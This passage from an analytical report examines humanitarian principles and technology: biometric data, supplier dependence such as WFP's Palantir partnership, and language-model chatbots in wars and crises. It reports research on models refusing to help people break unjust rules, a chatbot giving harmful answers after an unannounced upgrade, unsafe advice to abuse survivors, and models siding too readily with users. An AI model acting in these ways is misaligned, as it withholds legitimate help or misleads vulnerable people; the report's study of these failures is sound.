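Any list of names carries this risk, and in the Rohingya case names and home villages may have been as dangerous as thumbprints. But many people share a name, and someone at a checkpoint can give a false one. In Kenya, fingerprints prevented people from avoiding identification in these ways.

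The agency also can't easily call such an outcome unforeseeable. Front lines move, governments change and host states ask for data. An ICRC blog post on its biometrics policy reports that states have put pressure on aid organisations to disclose biometric data. In 2025, according to WFP, the Houthi authorities forced their way into UN offices and seized property. An agency that collects fingerprints in a war therefore needs to plan for the possibility that a party to the conflict will get hold of its servers.

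### Keeping the template on a card

The ICRC adopted its biometrics policy in August 2019, after 18 months of work. Hayes and Marelli (2023), who took part in that work, explain that under the policy the ICRC accepts biometrics as legitimate and useful but rules out central biometric databases in the short term. The ICRC reasons that stored biometric data makes a person permanently identifiable, which many of the people it helps may not want. It also considers protecting such data part of staying neutral, impartial and independent.

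The ICRC restricts biometric data to a device that the person keeps, such as a card. At enrolment, a machine makes a template of the person's fingerprint, writes it to the card and deletes its own copy. At a distribution, a scanner compares the person's finger with the template on the card. The agency can confirm that the card belongs to its holder without keeping anyone's fingerprints on file.

Biometric Update's *Red Cross adopts new biometric data policy* reports that the ICRC also does not make biometrics compulsory. It will share biometric data with a government only if five conditions are all met, including the person's permission. Such a rule helps when a government requests the data, but storing no biometric data also protects people if soldiers seize the database.

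With the card, the ICRC can't search for duplicates, as Swissinfo points out. In the example of a million people, the 4,000 who registered twice would keep drawing an extra 0.4 percent of the rations. An agency might well accept that loss to avoid holding a million fingerprints, and it would also stop wrongly flagging 1,000 people. The choice is harder where fraud is more widespread, as WFP believed it was in Yemen. People also lose cards, and a soldier who finds one in a woman's bag learns that she has dealt with the agency.

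Encrypting a central database helps only while the keys are safe. An agency also cannot protect biometric templates the way websites protect passwords. A website stores a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, and compares it with the hash of whatever the user types. This works because the user types exactly the same password each time. Two scans of one finger always differ slightly, and even a slight difference produces a completely different hash, so the comparison would fail.

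The ICRC has worked with two Swiss universities on ways to avoid this problem, including an aid distribution system in which people keep their own biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *Privacy protection system for biometrics developed to better ICRC humanitarian aid*. Another approach is to split each biometric template into two pieces, each meaningless alone, and give them to different organisations. The organisations' computers can then jointly check whether a new person matches anyone on file and reveal only yes or no.

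| Where the templates are | Can the agency find duplicates? | What a party gets by seizing them |
|---|---|---|
| Central database | Yes | Everyone's templates, if it can also get the keys |
| Card that the person keeps | No | One template for each card it finds |
| Split between two organisations | Yes | Nothing usable from one half; everything from both |

Contracts can add some protection. Southey wants donors to ban compulsory biometrics as a condition of aid. Any exception would need a written explanation of why other methods would not work, the shortest possible retention period and an end date. Southey also wants contracts to forbid passing data to any party to a conflict and to require proof of deletion when a programme closes. These terms would have helped in Kenya, where the records were kept for decades after the families left the camps. They would offer little protection if a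 government ordered an agency to hand over its data.

### The breach of ICRC data in 2022

In January 2022 the ICRC announced that hackers had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people, many of them missing, detained or separated from their families by war or disaster. The records came from at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies and included names, locations and contact details. The hackers had got in the previous November through a known flaw that the ICRC had not yet patched, and they went unnoticed for about 70 days. The ICRC took the servers offline, began contacting the people affected and said a month later that it had no evidence that anyone had published or traded the data.

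The ICRC had written one of the most careful data policies in the sector, and it still lost control of its tracing service's records through an ordinary security lapse. This supports its decision not to build a central store of fingerprints. But the tracing service could not have relied on cards kept by the people registered. It finds people by comparing a mother's inquiry in one country with a record of her son in another, so somebody has to hold both. An agency doing such work can limit the damage from a breach only by recording fewer details, deleting closed cases and installing security fixes on time.

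## Independence from governments, donors and technology suppliers

The principle of independence concerns a humanitarian agency's freedom to act. When the ICRC discovered the breach of its tracing records, it could take the servers offline itself. An agency that runs its warehouses, payments or chatbot on a company's software may have less of that freedom.

Under the Red Cross version of the principle, national societies are auxiliaries to their governments and subject to their countries' laws, but should keep enough autonomy to follow Red Cross principles at all times. An agency can therefore take a government's money, obey a host state's laws and buy a company's software and remain independent, provided it can refuse a demand that conflicts with its humanitarian aims.

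Neutrality concerns how an agency behaves towards the parties to a conflict, while independence concerns who else can decide what the agency does. Suppose a clinic treats everyone and never comments on the war, but one foreign ministry pays 80 percent of its costs. If the ministry tells the clinic to leave a district, it will probably have to leave, even though it has taken no side. A rich charity that answers to nobody could openly support one army, which would make it independent but not neutral.

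Donors have the most obvious power over agencies, as the US funding cuts of 2025 showed. Host states can require staff lists as a condition of access, as Israel did, or press for biometric records. Suppliers' power is easier to overlook because an agency that pays a company appears to be in charge.

### How a supplier gains a hold

Suppose the agency in the invented town buys a cloud service that tracks its food and runs its chatbot. The supplier's computers now hold the delivery routes and the conversations. Even if the contract says the agency owns these records, that is little help in a dispute if only the supplier can retrieve them. The supplier can also learn from records that contain no names. If the contract lets it use them to improve its products, the supplier could use a history of flooded roads and slow checkpoints to build a better route planner and sell it to an army.

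Governments can order companies to hand over data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider may have to disclose data it controls even when the servers are abroad, for example in Geneva. A 1946 convention makes the UN's archives inviolable wherever they are, but most NGOs have no such immunity. Sanctions can also make it illegal for a company to serve an organisation or a territory, even if it has a contract to do so.

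A supplier can change a model without telling the agency. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a study for the digital rights group Access Now, describes a chatbot called Karim that the start-up X2AI developed for displaced young people in Lebanon. The company later renamed it Tessa, and an American eating disorder association adopted it. Tessa gave only answers that people had written in advance until the company added generative AI during an upgrade, after which it began giving users potentially harmful answers. The company said the contract covered the upgrade, while the association said nobody had told it.

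In March, an aid agency might test how its chatbot answers questions about the war, and by April the supplier might have replaced the model. The agency can't inspect the new model's training, so it would have to run every test again, and it will do that only if it knows about the change.

The supplier's terms of use also limit what the agency can do. A general rule against graphic violence could stop the chatbot from recording a witness's account of a shelling. The agency could ask for an exception, but the supplier would decide whether to grant one.

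Leaving a supplier may cost more than staying, even when a rival is cheaper. Suppose an agency pays its supplier $2 million a year, a rival charges $1.5 million, and moving the data and retraining staff would cost $6 million. Over five years, staying costs $10 million and leaving costs $13.5 million. The supplier could raise its price to almost $2.7 million a year before leaving became cheaper. It could instead keep its price the same and ask for wider rights to the data, and the agency would have a similar reason to agree.

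### The World Food Programme and Palantir

WFP began a pilot with Palantir in 2017 and announced a five-year partnership in February 2019. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter from campaigners, says that Palantir's early funders included the CIA's venture capital arm and that its biggest customers are American military, intelligence and immigration agencies. The letter describes the 2019 agreement as pro bono work with a reported value of about $45 million, and lists a further $2.5 million in related contracts between 2017 and 2024. If the work was pro bono, Palantir was a donor to WFP as well as its supplier. An agency can easily accept free software, but replacing it later can be as expensive as replacing software it paid for.

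WFP argued that even small efficiencies bring large savings, because it was helping about 90 million people and buying 3 million tonnes of food a year. It said the pilot had already saved $30 million, according to Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics*. This is a serious argument from the principle of humanity, because money that WFP saves on transport can buy food.

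The partnership produced DOTS, a system that runs on Palantir's Foundry software. It brings WFP's records together so that staff can find information quickly and anticipate problems. For example, a planner might see that a ship is late and a warehouse nearly empty, and send trucks from elsewhere. WFP credits the partnership with an "instrumental role" in delivering more aid to more people.

Critics objected within days of the announcement. Elrha's *WFP and Palantir* describes an open letter to WFP and concerns about who would own the data, given Palantir's earlier work for the US military. Privacy International's *Palantir and the UN's World Food Programme are partnering* warned of risks to whole populations as well as individuals. In *The WFP and Palantir controversy should be a wake-up call*, Raymond, Walker McDonald and Chandran (2019) thought WFP was moving towards transparency but saw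 a problem for the entire sector.

Jean-Martin Bauer, WFP's director of food security analysis, told a UN committee that there was "no beneficiary data, no personal identifying information processed through the Palantir software". But Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership*, which presents a June 2026 report by the campaign group Tech for Bad, lists beneficiaries' data "in aggregate form" among the data WFP collects. Tech for Bad also found that WFP itself reports using DOTS and other applications with SCOPE, its platform for beneficiary records, for "data reconciliation".

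Bauer's claim about personal data and Tech for Bad's claim about the connection could both be true. To reconcile deliveries, DOTS might need to record only that 4,000 rations reached a village and that 3,900 people collected them. But a total for a small settlement shows roughly how many people are sheltering there, and a delivery route shows how their food gets in, both of which a besieging army would want to know. The Global Digital Justice Forum accepts that there is no proof of such misuse, but objects that nobody outside WFP can check without seeing the contract.

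WFP relies on DOTS to move food, and Palantir, or a government with power over Palantir, could interrupt the service. WFP's independence would therefore remain in question even if DOTS holds no names and every privacy concern is resolved.

### The audit and the renewal

On 7 August 2026, France 24 and PassBlue published an investigation based on a leaked World Food Programme audit from August 2025, according to Tech for Bad's petition *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (2026). Global Digital Justice Forum reports that the auditors rated the failures in privacy and risk management as high priority. They wrote that key privacy concerns about DOTS "have not been adequately addressed" and found no "clearly defined exit strategy". In 2020, legal auditors had reportedly flagged contract wording that let Palantir use data "for performance improvement".

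WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026) gives a milder account of what is probably the same audit. It summarizes a 2025 audit of data platforms and governance, which found that most key platforms have clear owners but that WFP needs to improve the governance of DOTS, define high-risk processing of personal data and assess the privacy risks of SCOPE. The overall rating was "some improvement needed", which does not contradict the leak, because an audit with a mild rating can still include serious findings. WFP's audit of its transport corridors got the same rating that year, although four of its six agreed actions were high priority. But if both accounts describe the same audit, the public summary omits the missing exit strategy, the finding that matters most for independence.

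WFP's difficulties with suppliers go beyond Palantir. In 2019 WFP's auditors found that it had no programme for managing outside companies' privacy and security risks, and no complete list of those companies. In another audit, they found that nobody was monitoring outside companies' access to WFP's live IT systems. Tech for Bad also cites a breach in May 2026 that affected the personal information of 600,000 households in Gaza. WFP says the breach was unrelated to Palantir's software, in which case dropping Palantir would not have prevented it.

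WFP has apparently renewed the partnership for another five years. When Tech for Bad started the petition on 11 August, it expected WFP to sign that month, but Global Digital Justice Forum dates the renewal to July. In October, APC's *Drop Palantir* (2026) still said that WFP had "reportedly" renewed. Kimery's *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (2026) described the exit strategy as unresolved as WFP prepared to renew. WFP is also about to lead a reform of supply chains across the UN, so other agencies could come to depend on the same software.

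WFP may have had good reasons to renew. It could have concluded that no rival matched DOTS, or that switching systems during a funding crisis would cost more than staying. But it could not have made that comparison properly without working out how it would leave and what that would cost. If it signed before doing so, the decision is hard to defend, even for someone who accepts everything WFP says about the data.

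In *Undoing Platform Humanitarianism*, Martin and Tsui take the partnership's survival as a sign that public objections can't stop such deals. One case is weak evidence for a general rule, but objections probably do lose force as staff build more of their work on a system, because the system becomes harder to give up.

### Software that arrives in an update

WFP chose Palantir deliberately, but Coppi found that aid organisations acquire most of their algorithmic tools without a comparable decision, because suppliers add them to products already in use. The study, funded by the German foreign office, covers software that analyses data to make predictions or decisions, or to give advice. Coppi drew on desk research, two workshops, private feedback sessions and 70 interviews with people in aid, government, universities and companies.

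An agency that compares suppliers' prices once, before signing, never assesses a feature added two years later. Staff also bring in tools themselves. Coppi cites a survey of 2,500 aid workers in which 93 percent had tried AI tools, while only 8 percent of organisations had integrated them. Interviews are a good way to learn how software enters an agency unnoticed, but they can't establish what share of tools enters this way.

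Coppi advises agencies to assume that any outside digital system may contain algorithmic tools, especially if they can't audit it. Procurement should become a continuing job in which several departments monitor changes in the product and the supplier long after the contract is signed. With Tessa, a routine check after each upgrade might have caught the new answers. Monitoring also takes staff time, and Coppi complains that procurement is already becoming more burdensome without becoming safer. A small local organisation using a free licence may have nobody to monitor the system.

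### Suppliers that also serve armies

Agencies use trucks, phones and word processors from companies with military customers, and a commander who objected to all of these would have to turn away nearly every agency. Palantir is a harder case because of what its executives have said. Alex Karp, its chief executive, has said the company's mission is to "give an unfair advantage to America", according to Global Digital Justice Forum. AFSC's *Palantir Technologies Inc* reports that Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, named Foundry among the products that Israel's military and intelligence agencies were using in February 2024. WFP built DOTS on Foundry. More recently, *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a leaked Pentagon memo directed up to $243.9 million to the company without a competition.

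Two customers can use the same software without seeing each other's records, so none of this shows that WFP's data reaches an army. But a family in Gaza or a Houthi official in Sana'a cannot check whether it does. Some governments are wary too. Medact's *Palantir Briefing March 2026* (2026) mentions fears about Palantir in an internal Swiss Army report.

An agency can't credibly present such a tool as independent to people at war with one of the supplier's customers, particularly when the supplier is proud of helping that customer. The same tool might not trouble anyone after a flood in a country at peace. WFP can't easily limit DOTS to peaceful settings, because it uses the tool for most of its logistics worldwide.

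An agency that wants a language model would also find it hard to avoid companies that supply the military altogether. Coppi presents OpenAI as a nonprofit that became a defence contractor, and finds that technology companies are replacing human rights commitments with pitches to the defence sector.

### Local models, shared models and contracts

Coppi considers it safest for aid organisations to lead development themselves, using open-source systems and outside providers they trust. An agency could download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Nobody could then change the model remotely, conversations would stay on those computers, and a chatbot using the model would work without an internet connection. The Lebanese Red Cross already has an offline assistant for operational security, and the ICRC is exploring open-weight models to support medical diagnosis.

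The main limit is hardware. A model stores what it has learned as numbers called parameters, and in compressed form each takes about half a byte. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, which a laptop can provide. One with 70 billion needs 35 gigabytes and a powerful workstation, and one with a trillion needs 500 gigabytes and a server with several specialised processors. Smaller models usually know less and make more mistakes in languages with little written text. The agency also needs an engineer to maintain the system, and Coppi doubts that most organisations can afford this in the near future.

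Running a model locally does not make it neutral. Abboud and colleagues found that seven models treated countries in conflict less evenly, and all seven were open-weight. An agency that downloads an open-weight model is no longer subject to the developer's later decisions, but the original training still affects how the model behaves.

Digital Watch's *Building trustworthy AI for humanitarian response* describes Jovan Kurbalija's proposal that the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement build AI from the knowledge of its own volunteers and staff, starting with small pilots on open-source models. Kurbalija argues that people will trust AI more if humanitarian organisations govern it, and that tasks such as translation and guidance for volunteers depend more on well-organised knowledge than on large amounts of computing power. The second claim is plausible for a first-aid manual, but less so for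 an unexpected legal question in a minority language, where a large commercial model would probably do better.

Shared tools also need steady funding. DEEP, a platform for analysing information about crises, grew out of the response to the 2015 Nepal earthquake and closed in 2025 because its funding ran out. If the Movement built its own model, it could come to depend on a few donors instead of a supplier.

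Aid groups that share software may still depend on technology suppliers. Signpost AI, a project led by the International Rescue Committee, gives other aid groups open-source tools for building chatbots. Its staff choose the documents that the chatbots may use and restrict automated answers to low-risk questions. But private companies train and maintain the underlying models.

Better contracts can make an agency less dependent on its supplier with the least loss of capability. An agency could require notice before any change to a model, the right to keep the old version for a time, and a ban on the supplier using the agency's data to improve its products. It could also require the supplier to return all records in a usable format and to report government demands for data when the law allows. A court order would still override these terms, and a small organisation has little power to negotiate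 them. The World Food Programme has much more, especially if it buys on behalf of the whole UN.

| Option | Main cost | Capability given up | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local open-weight model | Hardware and an engineer | Difficult tasks and less common languages, unless the agency can run a large model | The developer's original training |
| Shared Red Cross and Red Crescent model | Years of joint funding and upkeep | Breadth beyond the tasks it covers | Donors, and the developers of the open model underneath |
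| Commercial service with stricter terms | Lawyers, repeated testing and an up-to-date exit plan | Little | The supplier and its home government |

Whichever option an agency picks, it could switch the system off at one warehouse for a week to see whether staff can still get the food out. The warehouse would run somewhat less efficiently, and the agency should not try this during an emergency. But the agency would learn whether it could refuse a supplier's demand, and which records, skills and equipment it would need before it could do so.

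## Humanity and the use of language models in live crises

The other principles serve the principle of humanity, which is to relieve suffering. An agency stays independent so that nobody can order it away from people who are suffering, and neutral so that it can cross front lines to reach them. It uses impartiality to decide whom to help first.

For a chatbot, humanity means that people should suffer less because they used it, that it should do no harm, and that it should treat them with dignity. A perfectly even-handed assistant can still fail at this. Suppose the agency in the invented town tests its chatbot in both local languages and gets matching answers every time. The chatbot blames neither army, but it sends both communities to a clinic that closed in March. A paired-prompt test misses this error because it only detects differences between the groups, and the woman with the feverish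 child is still sent to a closed clinic.

To find such faults, the agency has to learn what people did after reading the reply and what they would have done without it. A mediocre answer can help someone who would otherwise have had none, but it does harm if it keeps them from asking the nurse next door. Much of the dispute about chatbots in crises depends on this comparison, which hardly anyone has measured.

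### Widespread use and few rules

Aid workers are already using AI while the dispute continues. In January 2026 the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space collected 1,729 survey responses, more than 80 percent of them from the Global South. Parkinson (2026), in *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?*, reports that 75 percent of respondents used AI daily or weekly, while 23 percent had a formal AI policy at work. Use had risen five percentage points since the first survey in 2025, but the share with a policy had risen only one point. Local organisations had the most daily users, but only 13 percent of them had a policy, compared with 39 percent of UN agencies.

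The organisers recruited through online campaigns, which probably drew more responses from people who already used AI, so the 75 percent figure may be too high for the sector as a whole. This bias is a weaker explanation for the gap between local groups and UN agencies. About 65 percent of respondents said AI had made their work more efficient, but this is the view of staff, not of the people they help. Thirty percent used custom-built agents, which can give wrong answers and also take unintended actions.

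One in ten respondents said their organisation did not intend to adopt AI. Parkinson, who co-leads the research, defends these organisations' right to refuse but points out that their staff will use it anyway. These organisations therefore still need a rule about what staff may type into it.

### Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms

The Emergency Response Rooms are volunteer groups that run kitchens, shelters and medical help across Sudan, where war broke out in April 2023. They are named after the WhatsApp chats where they first organised. The network has more than 700 rooms and 26,000 volunteers. In *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (November 2026), Ali, Lee and colleagues surveyed 89 volunteers and then interviewed 15, nine who used AI in their volunteer work and six who did not.

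Of the 89 participants, 49 used AI, 30 did not and 10 were unsure. Users mostly worked on their own phones, and the most common tools were ChatGPT and Gemini. They used AI mainly for translation (22 of the 49), data analysis (21) and social media posts (20). Most of this is office work, and much of it serves donors who read English. The researchers recruited participants through contacts in the network, so these shares can't be generalized to all 26,000 volunteers.

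In the interviews, volunteers described more urgent uses. One who organised food in Khartoum asked chatbots how to occupy children who could hear gunfire, and how to help people too frightened to eat. The same volunteer imagined a girl having a seizure when the journey to a doctor could kill her, and said the quickest thing would be to ask AI. Another volunteer, who was inspecting solar panels at a dialysis centre, had no measuring tape and little chance of returning. He gave Gemini photographs and asked whether shadows would fall on the panels, then took the answer to the engineer, who already knew of the problem.

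First aid for a seizure is the same on both sides of a front line, and a model may well have learned it correctly. It is less likely to have accurate local facts. One volunteer said that changing prices and exchange rates could alter the cost of a project within a week. Another used AI to organise material but never to decide what a community needed, because it "does not know the actual situation". Searching the web helps only if somebody has already written the facts down.

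War also made AI harder to access. One volunteer who used it described power cuts and network outages that delayed tasks and left a backlog. Only 45 percent of those surveyed had a stable enough internet connection, and 47 percent could charge a device when they needed to. A model stored on a laptop would work without the internet, but the laptop would still need charging.

Half of the respondents worried about exposing sensitive information. One woman used online storage for her lists of the women she helped, but said she would never give the lists to an AI tool. A man in South Darfur let AI draft project descriptions and added names and budgets by hand. Three others described similar limits, but their accounts suggested that they uploaded names, figures or original records, possibly after removing identifying details. Such limits give the people in these records weak protection because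 each volunteer applies them alone and in a hurry.

Using AI also risked making donors suspicious. One team wrote a funding proposal itself and used AI only to arrange it into tables, but the donor said it thought AI had written the whole thing. For a group whose kitchens run on donations, a donor's doubt could mean fewer meals. Ali and colleagues suggest that donors judge a report by the evidence for its claims, not by whether it reads like AI, which seems fair to people writing in a second language.

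The evidence on neutrality is more about the risk of carrying a phone than about the language model. A medical volunteer on the front line hid his phone or left it at the hospital because "having a phone was itself a crime", and he was not carrying it when armed men arrested him. They searched phones and could take messages or search histories as proof of support for the other side, which might lead to detention or death.

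A chatbot's even-handed answer would not protect a volunteer at such a checkpoint, because merely having asked which streets are safe may look like spying. An agency that offers a chatbot in a war should therefore let people use it without leaving a record on their phones, and should keep a way to get help without one.

Nobody has checked how good the AI's advice in Sudan was. The researchers invited volunteers to share their screens, and all but one declined for security and privacy reasons. The seizure was hypothetical, and the other cases are volunteers' own accounts. The people in most danger were the least likely to have the connection and safety needed to take part.

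### From an asylum prototype to supervised helplines

The Sudanese volunteers mostly used general chatbots, but aid organisations have also built their own. An early example shows a kind of mistake that still matters. Between October 2023 and January 2024, the Refugee Solidarity Network, a New York charity, built a prototype to answer questions about asylum in Turkey. Cole describes the prototype in *Navigating Humanitarian AI*. The team started with more than 120 questions and answers it had already published with a Turkish partner. Software converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a user typed a question, the software converted it the same way, found the stored texts with the closest numbers, and passed them to a language model to write a reply.

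The prototype did well when a question resembled one in the collection. But when a tester asked what to do if an asylum application was rejected, the software retrieved a text meant for people in detention, although the tester had not mentioned detention. The chatbot advised appealing to a court within fifteen days and gave the number of a detention hotline. Cole considers the statements correct but out of context, and a frightened reader might not notice that they apply to someone else. The software had matched the topic of the question but had no information about the person's situation, which a human adviser would have asked about first.

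The chatbot's answers were worst in Somali and Sorani Kurdish, where its grammar was poor and it handled gaps in its information properly less often. Poor translations of the source texts may have contributed. The test was informal and the models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how often today's chatbots would fail.

The International Rescue Committee (IRC) has gone much further. Its information service, Signpost, has reached 20 million people since 2015. In *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*, Jeannie Annan (2026), who leads the IRC's research and innovation, describes a six-month trial of an AI assistant in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. Staff scored its answers on whether they were safe, centred on the client and suited to people who had been through trauma. She reports that the pass rate rose from 52 to 77 percent and that staff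 said they worked about 70 percent faster.

That still left 23 percent of answers below standard. The IRC had a person review every reply and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model. At that failure rate, 1,000 questions would produce 230 bad drafts, and if reviewers caught nine in ten, 23 would still reach people who need help. The gain in speed is worthwhile only if it doesn't come from reviewers reading less carefully.

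After early trials like this one, the IRC built Signpost AI, its set of tools for making chatbots. It has piloted the resulting agents in eight countries, in some places in direct contact with users. International Rescue Committee staff draw four lessons from this work:

- Responsible AI is a matter of daily operations, such as working on slow connections and letting staff override the system.
- A tool lasts only if it fits into a larger service.
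- AI can be most useful where access is lowest.
- Partners are essential.

The third lesson rests on aprendIA, a chatbot that coaches teachers over messaging apps they already use. It began with about 400 teachers in north-eastern Nigeria and grew to 4,700. The fourth lesson is less comfortable, because the IRC is learning how far to rely on AI partly with support from companies that sell technology. Google.org, Cisco and Anthropic are among the partners that provided money, computing or technical help. The IRC openly acknowledges this, and also that it is not yet clear whether its current programmes will have the impact it hopes for.

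### Interviews that models misread

Agencies also use language models to find out what people need. A survey team may return from a camp with thousands of interviews and nobody to read them. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can sort such interviews by each speaker's main need, such as food, medical treatment or physical safety.

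The researchers compared 46 configurations of 20 models with two experienced human coders on 150 interviews. The interviews were in English and were synthetic because using real refugees' words to test software would have gone beyond what the refugees had agreed to. Each model sorted every interview seven times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. If chance would produce disagreement on 80 percent of interviews and the coders disagree on 8 percent, alpha is 0.9.

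By convention, 0.8 counts as reliable, and 32 of the 46 configurations reached it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 0.92, close to the 0.94 between the two people. Mistral Large 3 scored 0.17. Letting a model reason before answering made a large difference, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.65 to 0.84. Many agencies have no expert coders, so the better models might do this work more consistently than the overworked staff who do it now.

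But the models made more errors on some topics than on others. Marston and colleagues looked more closely at 14 of the reliable models and found that 13 had particular trouble with physical safety. Six were weak at recognising discrimination and tended to record the service that someone had been denied instead of the reason. If a clinic turns a man away because of his ethnicity and the model files his interview under "medical treatment", the agency may send the clinic more medicine, which won't help him if the clinic still refuses to treat him.

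People often describe danger and discrimination indirectly, partly because naming them can be risky. A model with high overall accuracy can therefore miss the people whom the principle of humanity most requires an agency to notice. The researchers recommend closer human review of the difficult categories. Reviewers would also have to read some of the interviews filed under food and medicine, since a mislabelled account of violence won't be filed under safety.

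GPT-OSS-120B, the only open-weight model among the seven with the fewest baseless answers, was one of the six that struggled with discrimination. An agency that ran it on its own computers to protect interviewees' privacy would have to check for that weakness. The study also has limits. The researchers disclose that Claude Opus 4.6 helped write the synthetic interviews and was among the models tested, and that their employer, KoboToolbox, offers AI coding in its software. Real interviews, in translation and from people in distress, are likely to be harder for the models than synthetic ones.

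### Survivors of gender-based violence

A chatbot could be the only confidential help available to a woman whose husband beats her if she has no counsellor within reach, or if the law where she lives requires counsellors to report rape to the police. Spencer and Masboungi (2025), in *Enabling access or automating empathy?*, take this argument seriously. They also cite research in which people disclosed sensitive matters more readily to chatbots than to other people, and a British service whose AI tools reportedly raised referrals to mental health care by 15 percent.

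They nevertheless conclude that the risks of chatbots that offer survivors a form of therapy in a crisis outweigh the benefits. A survivor's husband may read her phone, or she may describe the violence in euphemisms that the model misses. The Kenya Red Cross advertised its ChatCare bot as confidential, but the bot's terms said that the security of users' data could not be guaranteed and that users should share nothing personal. When one of the researchers posed as a survivor and disclosed violence to a chatbot, it repeatedly replied that its servers seemed to be down.

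Wrong advice can do more harm than no advice. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of privacy and safety advice outside crisis settings, found the most critical failures in at-risk situations such as domestic violence involving technology. When asked how to hide a location from an abuser, one model suggested visiting a shop in disguise because abusers seldom go to shops at midday. A model may also agree too readily with the user. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), an audit of answers about coercive control, starts from evidence that models tend to side with the user's account. This is dangerous when a woman has come to believe her partner's version of events.

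A disclaimer won't stop survivors from using a chatbot as a crisis service. Chayn, an organisation run by survivors and their allies, designed a chatbot to point women to information and local support, and involved survivors at every stage. It retired the bot in 2020 after chat logs showed people using it as a crisis service, which the designers had tried to prevent. Involving the community, as the SAFE AI framework also requires, did not let the designers predict how desperate people would use the bot.

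Spencer and Masboungi recommend using chatbots only where human services exist. Applied strictly, this rule would deny chatbots to women with nobody else to turn to, who are the people a last resort is meant to help. The rule makes more sense if the human services can be remote. During the Covid pandemic, Médecins Sans Frontières moved some counselling to WhatsApp and Skype, and a chatbot could refer a survivor to such a counsellor in another city. Where even that is impossible, a narrow tool that gives verified contacts and basic safety steps seems defensible, but one that imitates a therapist does not, because nobody can step in when it makes a mistake.

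### When the rule is the problem

Safety training can also make a model withhold help that someone needs. Suppose the army holding the invented town forbids displaced people to leave their street without a permit, then closes the permit office. The woman asks the chatbot how to get her feverish child to the clinic.

Many models would probably decline to tell her. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used an AI model to draft 1,290 requests for help in breaking a rule. In most of the requests, the rule did not deserve obedience because the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust, officials applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. In the rest, the rule was sound. They sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families and used another model to classify the replies.

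The models gave usable help in 24.6 percent of the cases where the rule did not deserve obedience, compared with 4.2 percent where it did. When the rule did not deserve obedience and helping required no dangerous knowledge, they still withheld help 59.6 percent of the time. They discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5 percent of all the cases where it did not deserve obedience and often declined anyway, so inability to see the problem does not explain most of the refusals. Grok 4 was more permissive and helped in 58 percent of those cases, but it also helped in a third of the cases where the rule was sound.

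These figures count a reply as a refusal if it offers sympathy, general information or a legal route but not the workaround the user asked for. Such a reply may be the best one for a displaced person. The models also had no system prompt, so an aid agency's chatbot might behave differently.

The reasons that made the models more likely to help are poorly suited to a neutral agency. The models helped most often, in 32.9 percent of cases, when the authority was illegitimate, and least often, in 22.7 percent, when the rule was valid but the user had a compelling reason to break it. A helpline that told the woman this army had no right to govern the town would be taking a side. It can avoid that question and base its reasoning on the child's illness, which matters just as much under the other army. International humanitarian law also requires every party to see that the sick receive care.

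The helpline should therefore tell her whether the order exempts medical cases, whether a nurse can come to her, and what has happened to people who went out without a permit. It should pass the case at once to staff who can ask the commander to let her through, which a neutral agency may be able to do but a general chatbot can't. It should not help her forge a permit, because soldiers might catch her and the agency would be deceiving a party to the conflict. But simply telling her to obey would fail the child. If staff can't arrange passage in time, she will have to choose between two dangers, and treating her with dignity means giving her the facts she needs to choose.

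A general assistant has no humanitarian access to lose, so it can discuss ways around the order more freely, provided it says plainly that it doesn't know who is guarding her street tonight.

### The case for adoption and the missing evidence

Annan argues that humanitarian organisations should be "all in" on AI because need is growing while funding shrinks. Aid has fallen by 25 percent since 2024, clinics are closing, and preventable deaths will follow. If AI can reach more people for less, an agency that refuses it out of caution also does harm. Annan accepts that people in crisis have the least power to refuse a technology or contest its errors, and concludes that agencies must try to make a tool fail before they release it and publish the failures they find.

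This is a better argument than enthusiasm alone, and the Signpost trial shows that the IRC was willing to hold a tool back. But the argument lacks evidence that people end up better off. The trial measured how staff rated the quality of answers. Annan expects aprendIA to reach nearly a million Nigerian children by the end of 2026 at about $0.20 each, but reaching children through a teacher's phone doesn't show that they learn to read. A tool that uses satellite images to find unvaccinated children could find 10 to 20 percent more of them and cut the cost per child by a quarter, but these are forecasts made before the pilots in Somalia had begun.

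The sceptics also lack evidence. Spencer and Masboungi examined five chatbots, mainly through their terms and public descriptions, and interviewed experts but no survivors, because they could not afford to do so safely. They show how harm could happen, but not how often it does or how it compares with the harm of having no help at all. They found no public research on mental health chatbots in conflicts, and they acknowledge that this lack of evidence is not in itself an argument against using them.

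Both sides need trials that compare a chatbot with whatever else the same money could buy. One British firm quoted about $170,000 for six weeks of testing a model. If a local caseworker cost $10,000 a year, that sum would employ 17 for a year. Such trials are possible, since *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) describes a pilot that randomly assigned Afghan women to different chatbots, one of which was instructed not to prompt survivors to recall traumatic memories.

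Even a good trial can miss rare but serious harm. If 1,000 people use a chatbot and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. Signpost's moderators have guided nearly 591,000 people one to one. At that rate, a chatbot serving as many people could seriously harm almost 1,800 of them, so an agency would have to keep looking for harm long after the trial ended.

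## Writing the principles into model behaviour and testing them

An agency has to decide what counts as a neutral answer before it can tell whether its chatbot's answers favour one side, and few agencies have written that down. As of December 2025, ACCORD, an Austrian Red Cross department that compiles information on asylum seekers' home countries, had no department-wide method for guiding its use of AI (ACCORD, 2026), although several aid organisations already had AI policies.

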